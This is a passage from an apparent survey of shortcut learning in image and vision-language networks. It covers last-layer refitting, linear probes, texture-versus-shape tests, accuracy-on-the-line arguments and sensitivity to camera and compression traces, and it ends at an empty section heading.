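Group DRO, which trains the whole network, did better by 3 points on MultiNLI and by less than a point on CelebA, but slightly worse on the other two.

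Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained with the usual 95 percent correlation between bird type and background scored 73.8 percent in the worst group on ordinary test images and 93.7 percent on the grey ones. Another network, trained without any birds on the wrong background, scored 38.4 percent on the ordinary images and 94 percent on the grey ones. Both had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced backgrounds, which scored 94.7 percent. However, all these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they may have encoded much of what distinguishes the birds before they were trained on Waterbirds.

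To see what happens without this head start, the researchers used Shah and colleagues' design, which joins an easy digit to a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 percent of the training images, a new linear readout recovered the harder cue almost as accurately as a network trained on that cue alone. When the digit always matched, the network's accuracy in the worst group was 0 percent. A new readout still worked well in that case if the harder picture showed other digits or clothes, but not if it showed cars and trucks, the hardest of the three. These results fit the starvation account, in which exceptions to the shortcut preserve some of the training signal for the intended cue.

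Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same method to test what group DRO changes. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 percent with standard training and 90.6 percent with group DRO. After they refitted the last layer of each model on balanced data, the accuracies were 91.1 and 90 percent. Across six datasets, including chest X-rays and satellite images, no special training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after refitting. Group DRO therefore seems mainly to improve how the last layer weights the cues and to do little for the encoder.

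The encoder still limits what refitting can achieve. Izmailov and colleagues found that the network's design and earlier training strongly affected the refitted score, and a stronger pretrained network reached 97 percent on Waterbirds. The limit is clearer for texture. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of a standard ImageNet network on pictures with altered textures, its shape bias rose from 21.4 to 34 percent, compared with 81.4 percent for a network trained on those pictures from the start.

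Refitting also does not explain why the original last layer weighted the cues badly. On the data view, the cause is the biased data that layer learned from. Like reweighting, refitting requires someone to know which cue to balance.

### What a successful probe proves

The refitted last layer is a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on a frozen representation to predict some property of the input. If a probe predicts the property accurately on new inputs, the representation contains information about that property in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

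A probe has to be tested on inputs it wasn't trained on, because it has so many weights. With a representation of 2,048 numbers, a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of 2,000 images, including a random one. The kinds of bird also have to be balanced across backgrounds, or a probe for the kind of bird could succeed by using the background.

Even a sound probe does not show that the network's own answers depend on the property. To establish this dependence, researchers have to alter the relevant part of the representation and see whether the answers change. The probe also does not show that training put the information there, since a linear rule can sometimes decode a cue from an untrained network. A probe also has an advantage over the network's own readout, because it learns from labelled examples of the exact question being tested.

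A probe can fail even when the representation contains the information. For example, if a representation contains the two inputs to the XOR problem, a linear probe for the label would do no better than guessing, but a small nonlinear readout could get every answer right.

### Clean and skewed layers

Last-layer refitting treats everything before the last layer as a single unit. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided four kinds of image network into six blocks each, with the final linear layer as the last block. They made two versions of each dataset: a clean one, in which the unintended cue was unrelated to the label, and a skewed one, in which the cue almost always matched the label.

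They then trained pairs of networks side by side. The two networks in each pair shared some blocks, which learned from one version of the data. The remaining blocks of one network learned from the other version. The table shows the simplest case, a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds. The last two error rates are calculated from the shares of the extra error that Tsoy and Konstantinov report.

| Blocks before the last layer learned from | Last layer learned from | Error on clean test images |
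|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 2.1% |
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 18.2% |
| Skewed data | Clean data | about 7.4% |
| Clean data | Skewed data | about 2.2% |

Training only the last layer on clean data removed about two-thirds of the extra errors. Across the datasets and networks in the main comparison, it removed between 67 and 88 percent, which agrees well with Kirichenko and colleagues' results. The remaining errors reflect a loss of the intended cue before the last layer.

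The bottom row is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the readout view. When the encoder had learned from clean data, training the last layer on skewed data did almost no harm. The same was true on CIFAR-10, where the unintended cue was a watermark. On CelebA, the last layer accounted for more of the harm, up to 17.5 percent. In most cases, the shortcut depended on both an encoder that made the unintended cue prominent and a readout that relied on it.

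A successful repair therefore does not show where the fault began. In one network trained on the watermarked pictures, using a last layer trained on clean data removed 81 percent of the extra errors. Training only one middle block on clean data, and the other blocks on skewed data, removed 76 percent.

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly add the unintended cue and deeper layers mostly forget the intended one. "Forget" is slightly misleading, because by their measure most of the forgetting happens in the last layer, where a cue can go unused even though the encoder still supplies it. The depth at which networks picked up the unintended cue also varied, from mostly the early and middle blocks for the watermark to mostly the block just before the last layer for the gender cue in CelebA.

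### Image encoder or language model

In a vision-language model, the readout includes an entire language model. If the combined system misses a visual detail, the image encoder may have lost it or the language model may have failed to use it.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) argues that the encoder is at fault. Many of these models use CLIP's image encoder, so the researchers searched for pairs of images that CLIP confuses. They kept pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so guessing would earn 25 percent. People answered 95.7 percent of the individual questions correctly. All the models except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25 percent on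 the pairs.

The researchers sorted the questions into nine types, such as direction, number and viewpoint. The types that were hard for CLIP also tended to be hard for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models built on CLIP-style encoders, with correlations above 0.7. However, these correlations are based on only nine types, some of which may be hard for any model. The researchers got stronger evidence from an intervention. When they replaced part of CLIP's output with DINOv2's and retrained the model, the model did better on the pairs but worse at following instructions.

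Other researchers have found that the full vision-language model does worse than its encoder. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) found that ten vision-language models were much worse than CLIP-type classifiers at naming what an image showed, although the LLaVA and BLIP models among them use the same encoders as those classifiers. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) similarly attributes errors on very simple tasks to the language model's failure to turn visual information into correct answers.

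These findings conflict less than they seem to. *Eyes Wide Shut?* selected pairs of images on which CLIP does badly, so its results show that the encoder can be at fault, but not how often it is. Classification results are biased the other way, because CLIP is good at classification. Even in the selected pairs, CLIP may not have lost the detail completely. Two representations of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 0.32 apart, compared with 1.41 for two unrelated ones. A readout sensitive to the direction in which they differ could separate them. CLIP's overall summary of an image may also omit details that remain in the visual tokens passed to the language model.

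The language model can sometimes make up for a weak visual encoder. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, switched off parts of the attention mechanism in three models built on CLIP. This left the visual representations with less information about their context, but the language model largely recovered the lost performance.

A more direct way to settle the dispute is to follow the same information through the model. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes on the outputs of the encoder, the connecting network and the language model, and compared them with the model's answers. If a probe succeeds on the encoder's output but fails after the connecting network, that network has lost the information or made it harder to read. If a probe succeeds on the language model's output and the answer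 is still wrong, the information was present but the answer did not reflect it.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how common the two kinds of error are by probing a model's layers for evidence of an object and of its colour, material or shape. They estimated that LLaVA had encoded the necessary evidence in 84.4 percent of its errors, and Qwen in 70 percent.

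Such estimates need a correction for the probe's mistakes. Suppose a probe detects the evidence in 80 percent of errors, never misses it, and falsely detects it in 20 percent of cases where it is absent. If p is the true share of errors in which the evidence is encoded, then p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.8, so p is 75 percent. Veikherman and colleagues allow for imperfect probes and derive conservative lower bounds of 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61 percent for Qwen. Most errors on simple attributes like these therefore seem to arise after encoding. The share may differ for finer details, such as the direction a dog faces.

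### Answers without an image

One reason a language model might not use visual information is that it can often produce a plausible answer from the question alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 a set of 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described details of the missing images with no sign of doubt more than 60 percent of the time.

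Four of the models also kept, on average, 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on six standard tests of image and video understanding when the images and videos were removed. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing, so the figure overstates how well the models did without them. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5 percent with the images and 43.8 percent without them, which is 71 percent of its usual score. Guessing would give 20 percent, so GPT-5.1 kept 57 percent of its advantage over guessing.

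The questions themselves evidently contain cues. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outperformed the leading vision-language models, as well as radiologists, whom it beat by more than 10 percent on average. They also told GPT-5.1 that the images were missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell in most categories, so asking a model to guess may underestimate how many questions it can answer without the images.

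None of this shows that models ignore images when they have them, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that it does. In a more relevant analysis, they removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 23 percent of MicroVQA. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 got only 15.4 percent of the remaining questions right, less than random guessing would. When the text suggested a wrong answer, seeing the image seldom led the model to the right one. But the remaining questions were probably harder than average, and the filter removed many others by chance, since three models guessing independently would eliminate 49 percent of five-option questions.

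*Mirage Probes* (2026) describes a method that compares each answer a model gives with the image present to the one it gives without the image. The researchers use the comparison to label some of the answers given with the image as mirage-like, then test whether a probe can recover the label from the model's internal representations. The label is only a proxy, because the image and the text can each lead a model to the same answer.

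### Five-legged dogs

Pictures that contradict common knowledge avoid this ambiguity, because the picture and the knowledge lead to different answers. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made small changes to pictures of familiar things. They added a fifth leg to mammals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed pieces from chessboards. They asked models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

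Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17.05 percent on the altered pictures, and only 2.12 percent on the altered animals. In 75.7 percent of cases they gave the answer that would have been right for the familiar version, a clear form of resemblance-matching.

The models could have scored perfectly on the unaltered pictures without counting, just by knowing that dogs have four legs. Some models trained specifically to count averaged 36.02 percent, so poor counting may explain part of the failure. But the models' errors were not random miscounts. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose to 38.14 percent and the share of expected answers fell to 35.12 percent.

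Expectations can come from the image itself as well as from knowledge of the world. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, with one exception. The models counted the marks in the exceptional cell correctly only 22.44 percent of the time, and 43.45 percent of their answers fitted the surrounding pattern. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports a similar failure with optical illusions, where many models keep the same answer after a change to the picture reverses the correct one. The paper lists entangled visual representations and the language model's expectations among the likely causes.

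To locate the fault, Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of image encoders. The probes counted the animals' legs with 95.26 percent accuracy, which is strong evidence that encoders can represent an extra leg. But the five models in the main test are closed to outside researchers, so the probed encoders must have come from other models. The probes also had to learn only this one task.

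More recent models do considerably better. In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several on 128 questions from the same benchmark. GPT-6 Luna scored 50.8 percent, Claude Haiku 5.5 62.8 percent and Qwen3.8-27B 74.7 percent. Vo and colleagues used a different selection of questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but near-total failure on these pictures is no longer typical.

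Zhang and colleagues also improved the Qwen model by editing its weights. They first changed the layer that takes in patches of the image so that the model processed each picture as if it were enlarged, which raised the score to 78.4 percent. They then wrote a counting procedure into 0.23 percent of the weights, in the blocks that process the question and the image together, and the score rose to 91.1 percent. Random changes of the same size in the same places gave no improvement. The second edit did not change the image-input layer, so the model apparently already had the visual detail it needed for many of the additional correct answers.

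Another possible explanation is that the edited model merely learned to avoid giving the usual number. Such a model could also score well because, outside the optical illusions, all the benchmark's test pictures depart from what a viewer would expect. Zhang and colleagues developed their edits on questions from the same benchmark, and on five benchmarks that they kept out of development, the counting edit added only 1.9 points on average. Testing the edited model on equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures would show whether it had learned to count or had acquired a new shortcut.

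## The view that shortcut reliance is overstated

Sceptics accept that networks sometimes take shortcuts, but they think researchers have exaggerated how common and serious the problem is. They argue that the intended rule is only a human convention, and that people use unintended cues as well. They also argue that the most famous evidence, the pictures of cats with elephant skin, reflects flaws in the test. They point out that models that are more accurate on ordinary test data are usually more accurate on shifted data too, which suggests that better models will solve much of the problem.

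### People and networks on the same pictures

Someone who sees a brown blur in a pasture will guess that it is a cow, and will usually be right. People also often ignore clearly visible cues that are good predictors of the answer. Since people choose the rule a network is meant to learn, it seems unfair to fault the network for departing from it in ways that people do too.

Some intended rules may not be learnable from images. In *Visual Categorization*, Wang (2026) describes how monkeys can apply many rules to new images, such as animate versus inanimate, but fail on categories that human culture defines. They therefore behave more like networks trained on images alone than like people. A network that fails on such a category may lack knowledge that people get from elsewhere, in which case its failure is little evidence of a preference for easy cues.

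The reply is that accuracy before and after a change to the picture doesn't depend on anyone's choice of rule, and researchers can measure it in people and networks alike. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues did this with 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the 16 category names. Some pictures were intact. In others, the researchers had weakened one kind of information:

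- To disrupt the overall shape, they cut the picture into a grid of 9 squares and shuffled them.
- To disrupt local shape, meaning the shape of small parts, they did the same with 36 squares.
- To weaken texture, they smoothed fine surface detail with a filter that mostly preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

The table shows accuracy on the intact pictures and the percentage of that accuracy that remained after each change. ResNet-50 appears twice, once with basic training and once with a modern training recipe.

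| Viewer | Accuracy on intact pictures | 9 shuffled squares | 36 shuffled squares | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.0 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 93.6 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

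People and the basic ResNet-50 did almost equally well on the intact pictures, but shuffling 36 squares hurt the network's performance far more. Whatever rule it was meant to learn, the network evidently could make less use of other information once its usual cues were gone. CLIP's performance, however, fell hardly more than people's. The comparison is therefore evidence against the sceptics' view for older networks but supports it for some newer ones.

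The near-tie on intact pictures arose partly because the researchers mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, which gave the networks an advantage. People might also have done better on the shuffled pictures if they had seen them for longer.

### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues concluded from their cat-and-elephant images that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape. This seemed to conflict with an earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (2016), in which Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck found that networks trained on photographs became sensitive to small variations in shape and could account for many human judgements of shape.

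In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte offered an explanation for networks' preference for texture, saying that texture can be thought of as shape at a fine scale. Far more pixels carry information about an object's surface than about its boundary, and a network's first steps detect small features such as lines and edges. Texture is therefore the more available cue, in the sense used earlier.

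Sceptics think the test itself produced much of the difference. The images may favour texture, as described earlier. Burgert and colleagues add that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have encouraged them to go by shape when unsure.

Many of the images are also hard to interpret. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in a sample of them. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is complete agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People may therefore have named the cat partly because they couldn't tell what the skin was.

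The networks' scores depend heavily on which answers the researchers allow. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all the categories they had learned, the networks named the shape's category 4 percent of the time on average and the texture's category 21 percent. When the choice was restricted to the benchmark's own categories, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 0.16 (4/25) with the free choice and 0.40 (20/50) with the restricted one. The networks chose texture more often than shape under both conditions, but with the free choice they named neither category for about three-quarters of the images.

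Kim and colleagues built a replacement benchmark with clearer images, in which agreement between people was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. They scored each cue separately, by how high the network ranked the correct category among all its categories. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this benchmark, compared with 0.77 on the original. But the new score is better evidence of which cues a network can use than of which it prefers, because a network that can recognise each cue on its own may still follow texture when the two conflict.

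### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues smooth an image's texture or shuffle squares of the image, rather than presenting conflicting cues. If a network relies mainly on texture, smoothing should reduce its accuracy the most, and shuffling should have little effect because each square keeps its texture. The basic ResNet-50 showed the opposite pattern, retaining 80 percent of its accuracy after smoothing and 28 percent after 36 squares were shuffled. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

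Their results also suggest that the reliance can change while the network's design stays the same. The modern training recipe more than doubled what ResNet-50 retained after the finer shuffling. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same design on different kinds of picture, it depended most on local shape for everyday photographs, more on colour for medical images and more on texture for satellite images. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues instead that texture bias comes from the design of purely feed-forward convolutional networks and that more data or altered training images will not correct it. The difference between the two versions of ResNet-50 is evidence against the strongest form of that claim, although neither version is as robust as a person.

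The suppression method is weak because its changes may not be equally severe. When Burgert and colleagues measured this, a smoothing filter with almost the same settings left 52 percent of the texture in a picture, while shuffling 36 squares left 18 percent of the shape. The network might have lost more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling destroyed more.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They pointed out that low-level measures can mislead, since moving a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape scores without making the object any harder to recognise. Instead they measured how well a fixed set of hand-designed features separates the categories. J is the spread between the categories' averages divided by the spread within categories, and the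 damage done by a change is

$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{intact}}}$$

If a change reduces J from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to weaken texture and warped them to weaken shape, then compared the effects at equal damage. All five convolutional networks they tested retained less accuracy after blurring than after warping, which suggests they relied more on texture.

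This does not restore the original finding, because Jiang and colleagues changed the methods of suppression as well as the comparison. They used smooth warping where Burgert and colleagues had shuffled squares. Even at settings not matched for damage, four of their five networks lost more from blurring than from warping. Their blur also weakened edges, so it would hurt a network that relied on local shape too. It reduced one measure of shape to 57 percent of its original value, whereas the edge-preserving filter had left the same measure at about 86 percent. Equal damage to hand-designed features also does not guarantee equal damage to the information a trained network uses.

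### Small parts and the whole outline

Dividing "shape" into local and global shape removes much of the conflict. Local shape is the form of small pieces, such as the curve of an ear, and global shape is how those pieces fit together.

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, by Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), proposed this division early in the dispute. According to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later account of the work, networks classified a teapot with a golf ball's surface by its texture and did badly on glass ornaments that people recognise easily. The researchers then made two kinds of changes to silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. When they scrambled the parts but kept many of the local edges, human accuracy fell to 28 percent, while the networks' labels stayed the same. When they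 kept the overall shape but changed the local contours, people had no difficulty and the networks failed.

A network that recognises things by local shape would produce most of the results in this dispute. In a picture of a cat with elephant skin, the skin is full of small folds and edges, while the cat's shape adds edges only along its outline, so the network classifies the picture as an elephant. Cutting a 224-pixel-wide picture into 9 squares leaves pieces about 75 pixels wide, large enough to contain a whole eye or wheel, and the network still does fairly well. With 36 squares, the pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts go through many of these parts and accuracy falls sharply.

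People also lost little accuracy when images were split into 9 shuffled squares. Such a test shows whether a viewer needs the global shape, and neither people nor networks need it much when the parts are clear. Researchers have to remove the other cues to find out whether a viewer can use global shape.

In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Biyu He, Mugihiko Kato and colleagues at New York University altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs on them. The news agency dpa-AFX described the study in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. Some pictures were plain black silhouettes, some showed only a patch of texture such as fur, and others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its overall outline. No network reproduced the full pattern of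 human results. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

In another experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name them, but most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window grille" or "chain mail". These images share a problem with the elephant-skin images, because a cat-shaped patch of crosses looks something like a crossword. The plain silhouettes are better evidence, since they contain no competing pattern.

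Networks trained on images and text together came closer to human accuracy overall, but lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the objects' overall shape or tested that shape alone. CLIP's near-human scores in Burgert and colleagues' experiment are therefore not evidence that it uses global shape as people do. It may have become better at recognising objects from fragments. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, had also found that newer designs and training methods did not make networks sensitive to how the parts of an animal's silhouette fit together.

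The gap between people and networks may arise partly because silhouettes are unlike the photographs the networks learned from, while people have seen plenty of them. That doesn't explain why the networks in the 2018 study kept recognising silhouettes after the researchers had scrambled them, since those pictures were at least as unfamiliar. Silhouettes also leave out some information about shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that shading and contours inside the object convey shape too.

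The original claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture now looks too strong. There is better evidence that they use global shape much less than people do, because it comes from several kinds of test. However, recognising objects by their parts works on almost all ordinary photographs, and it becomes a shortcut only when the parts are missing or misleading.

### Accuracy on the line

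The sceptics' remaining argument does not depend on any particular cue. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on ordinary and shifted test data. When each model's accuracy on shifted data is plotted against its accuracy on ordinary data, the points lie close to a rising line for many shifts. This held across different model designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. According to *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), several earlier papers that introduced new benchmarks had reported the same relation.

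If ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data well, special methods against shortcuts may be unnecessary, and developers can build more accurate models instead. The argument is strongest where the shifts are natural. Miller and colleagues tested three datasets from WILDS, a collection with shifts that occur in practice, such as data from new hospitals or later years.

| Dataset | Task | Main change in the shifted data | Relation between the two accuracies |
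|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW-WILDS | Classify satellite images | Later years | Strong |
| iWildCam-WILDS | Identify animals in wildlife-camera pictures | New camera locations | Strong |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | Classify tissue slides | New hospital | Weaker |

They also found strong relations for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and for an artificial task about the position of objects, but weaker ones for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10.

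Models can lie on a tight line and still lose a lot of accuracy on shifted data, and the loss may not disappear as they improve. Suppose one model scores 80 percent on ordinary data and 60 percent on shifted data, another scores 90 and 75, and all other models lie on the straight line through these two points. The correlation is perfect, but a model with no errors on ordinary data would still get 10 percent of the shifted data wrong. In Li, Kumar and Pathak's results on FMoW, for example, the generative classifier beat the discriminative one by 11.7 points on ordinary data and 8.3 points on shifted data, so it had the larger gap between the two kinds of data.

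Accuracy on shifted data can rise with accuracy on ordinary data even when the better models are the ones that take the shortcut. In the earlier example, an animal's shape gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and the background 95 percent, so a model that uses only the background beats one that uses only shape on ordinary data. If the background is right 92 percent of the time in the shifted data, the background model still wins, by 92 to 90, and the line between the two models slopes upwards. The line slopes downwards only if the background's reliability falls below 90 percent. At 70 percent, for example, the background model loses by 20 points.

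Salaudeen and colleagues made a more general version of this reply in 2025, arguing that a benchmark may not test for spurious correlations at all if models with higher accuracy on the original data also have higher accuracy on the shifted data. A suitable test needs a shift large enough that a model relying on the unintended cue does worse than one that ignores it.

Descriptions of the benchmarks support this view. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the shifted images in FMoW-WILDS were taken several years after the training images and do not reverse the spurious correlations in the training data. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) notes that in standard tests of generalisation to new domains (new sources or styles of image), the features that identify a domain usually don't correlate with the classes. A model therefore gains little by using those features as a shortcut.

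Ordinary accuracy can be a very poor guide to how a model performs when researchers reverse the correlation. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes tests on medical data in which an artificial cue was extremely correlated with the label during training and had the opposite correlation in the test. Models with standard training relied completely on the cue and scored below chance. Another model did exceptionally well on the reversed data, but only because it had learned the reversed correlation, so it would have failed elsewhere. A high score on shifted data therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned the intended cue.

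The relation can also turn negative without a deliberate reversal of this kind. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can cause this. They proved it for linear classifiers, and also report that it can occur when a shortcut overshadows the more complex intended cue.

Sceptics can answer that extreme reversals are rare outside the laboratory, and that WILDS is closer to the conditions in which people use these models. That is a fair point about how often shortcuts do harm. It doesn't show that better models have stopped using them, because a mild shift gives a model little reason to stop. (Whether larger language models outgrow their shortcuts is a separate question, discussed later.)

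### Failures that none of these arguments explains away

The pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues holds up best against these objections. The intended rule is clear, because no reasonable user would want a diagnosis to depend on which hospital took the X-ray. The X-rays were ordinary images, without conflicting textures or shuffled squares. And as the researchers drew more of the pneumonia cases from one hospital, the network did better on familiar sources and worse elsewhere, which is the opposite of the accuracy-on-the-line pattern.

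The objections also do not undermine Shah and colleagues' results on banded data, though the data are artificial. The networks did not use a perfectly predictive cue and lost accuracy even on data like the training data, so this counts as a failure even without a human standard or a distribution shift.

The sceptics are right that the CLIP networks relied on the carton watermark shortcut less than ResNet-50 did, but the networks still used it.

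## Whether missing a small difference and taking a shortcut are the same fault

If networks take shortcuts, this might also explain why they miss small differences. On this argument, a network relies on a coarse cue because that cue was usually enough in training, so it gives the same answer for two similar inputs that share the cue. For instance, a network that classifies animals by background will give the same answer for a cow and a horse in the same field. If the two faults are the same, any method that stops networks from taking shortcuts should also improve fine discrimination.

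The argument depends on three assumptions: that shortcuts rely on coarse cues, that a network misses a small difference only because an easier cue was enough, and that relying on a coarse cue is always a shortcut. None of these is true in general.

A network can rely on a coarse cue without taking a shortcut. One that tells birds apart by shape and colour but confuses two species of gull is using the intended cues too crudely. Its mistakes will show up on ordinary test data that include both species, whereas a network that relies on a shortcut will do well on such data.

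The two faults also produce different errors. A network that relies on the background changes its answer when someone moves the cow to a beach, although the right answer stays the same. Missing a detail would not by itself cause that change. Researchers can therefore tell the faults apart by changing the suspected cue and leaving the decisive detail alone.

### Shortcuts made of fine detail

Networks rely on some cues that are too fine for people to see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied patterns they call non-robust features. These patterns predict an image's category well, but a tiny change to the image can disrupt them. They look like noise to people, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023).

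*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues altered images very slightly so that a network would misclassify them, then labelled each image with the category the alteration suggested. The labels would have looked wrong to a person. The researchers trained a new network on these images alone, and it classified new, unaltered images well, so it must have learned from the faint patterns in the alterations. When they removed such patterns, called non-robust features, from the training images, networks resisted such alterations better but became less accurate on natural images.

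These networks were detecting finer differences than people can. It is less clear whether they were taking a shortcut, because some of the faint patterns may be part of what the object looks like. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates patterns entangled with meaningful ones from artefacts of the dataset, and only the artefacts are clearly spurious.

Traces of the camera are a clearer case, because nobody wants a network to recognise an object by the device that photographed it. Photographs also carry traces of later processing, such as JPEG compression, which shrinks files by discarding fine detail. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to read such traces from 47 image encoders. For some encoders trained with images and text, the probes identified which of six compression settings an image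 had with more than 80 percent accuracy, where guessing would achieve 17 percent.

A probe trained to identify the camera might rely on the subject of the photograph, since people photograph birds and buildings with different equipment. To limit this, Ramos and colleagues hid the central 95 percent of each picture. The probes still picked the correct manufacturer out of nine more than 20 percent of the time for every encoder trained with text, and more than 30 percent of the time for some. Random guessing would be right 11 percent of the time.

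The traces also affected what the encoders treated as similar. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner among other pictures. Encoders did worse when the other pictures came from the same kind of camera as the first photograph, and one that was otherwise almost perfect could fall below 85 percent. When an encoder made this error, it rated a picture of something else as more similar than a near-identical picture of the same thing.

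In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) showed that networks can learn this sensitivity as a shortcut. They assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 compression settings and varied the proportion of training images that received their category's setting. As the proportion rose, probes identified the compression setting more accurately from the trained networks. The networks also became more accurate on test images with the same link between setting and category, but when the link was strong, they became less accurate on the original test images.

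Camera settings had a similar effect. The researchers trained CLIP-style networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs, which differed in how strongly the settings were linked to the topic. For example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stronger links generally made the camera interfere more with recognition.

The harm in ordinary use is probably smaller than these experiments suggest. In the 1,000-category version of ImageNet, compression and category are naturally only weakly associated, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Ramos and colleagues assigned processing settings to the training images at random, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when all the images had the same setting.

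### Sharp on one cue and blind to another

An encoder can have both faults, as CLIP does. In Ramos and colleagues' tests, 70 percent of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in one CLIP model's representation came from the same kind of camera, smartphone or not, compared with 54 percent for DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. Yet *Eyes Wide Shut?* found pairs of pictures that CLIP confused and DINOv2 separated, even though the differences were as plain as the direction a dog was facing. Since CLIP picks up camera traces, an inability to register fine detail can't explain why it misses the dog's direction.

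The training objective may better explain which details a network keeps. If camera type correlates with the subject of a photograph, it helps the network match the photograph to its caption. The direction a dog faces helps only if captions mention it. On this account, a network keeps the details that reduce its loss, whatever their size in the image.

Training a network not to take shortcuts could even make it worse at noticing small differences. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting them to greyscale during training greatly reduced a network's sensitivity to traces. Reducing sensitivity to compression also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera type, unlike in the Whac-A-Mole experiments, where suppressing one shortcut seemed to strengthen another. But a network trained to ignore blur and colour shifts may be worse at noticing them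 when they matter.

The same traces can be the intended cue in another task. Stojnić and colleagues trained some networks on images whose compression was strongly linked to their category, and these networks were better at telling generated images from real ones. Removing all such detail would therefore protect an object classifier but might make a detector of generated images worse.

### Missing a difference without a shortcut

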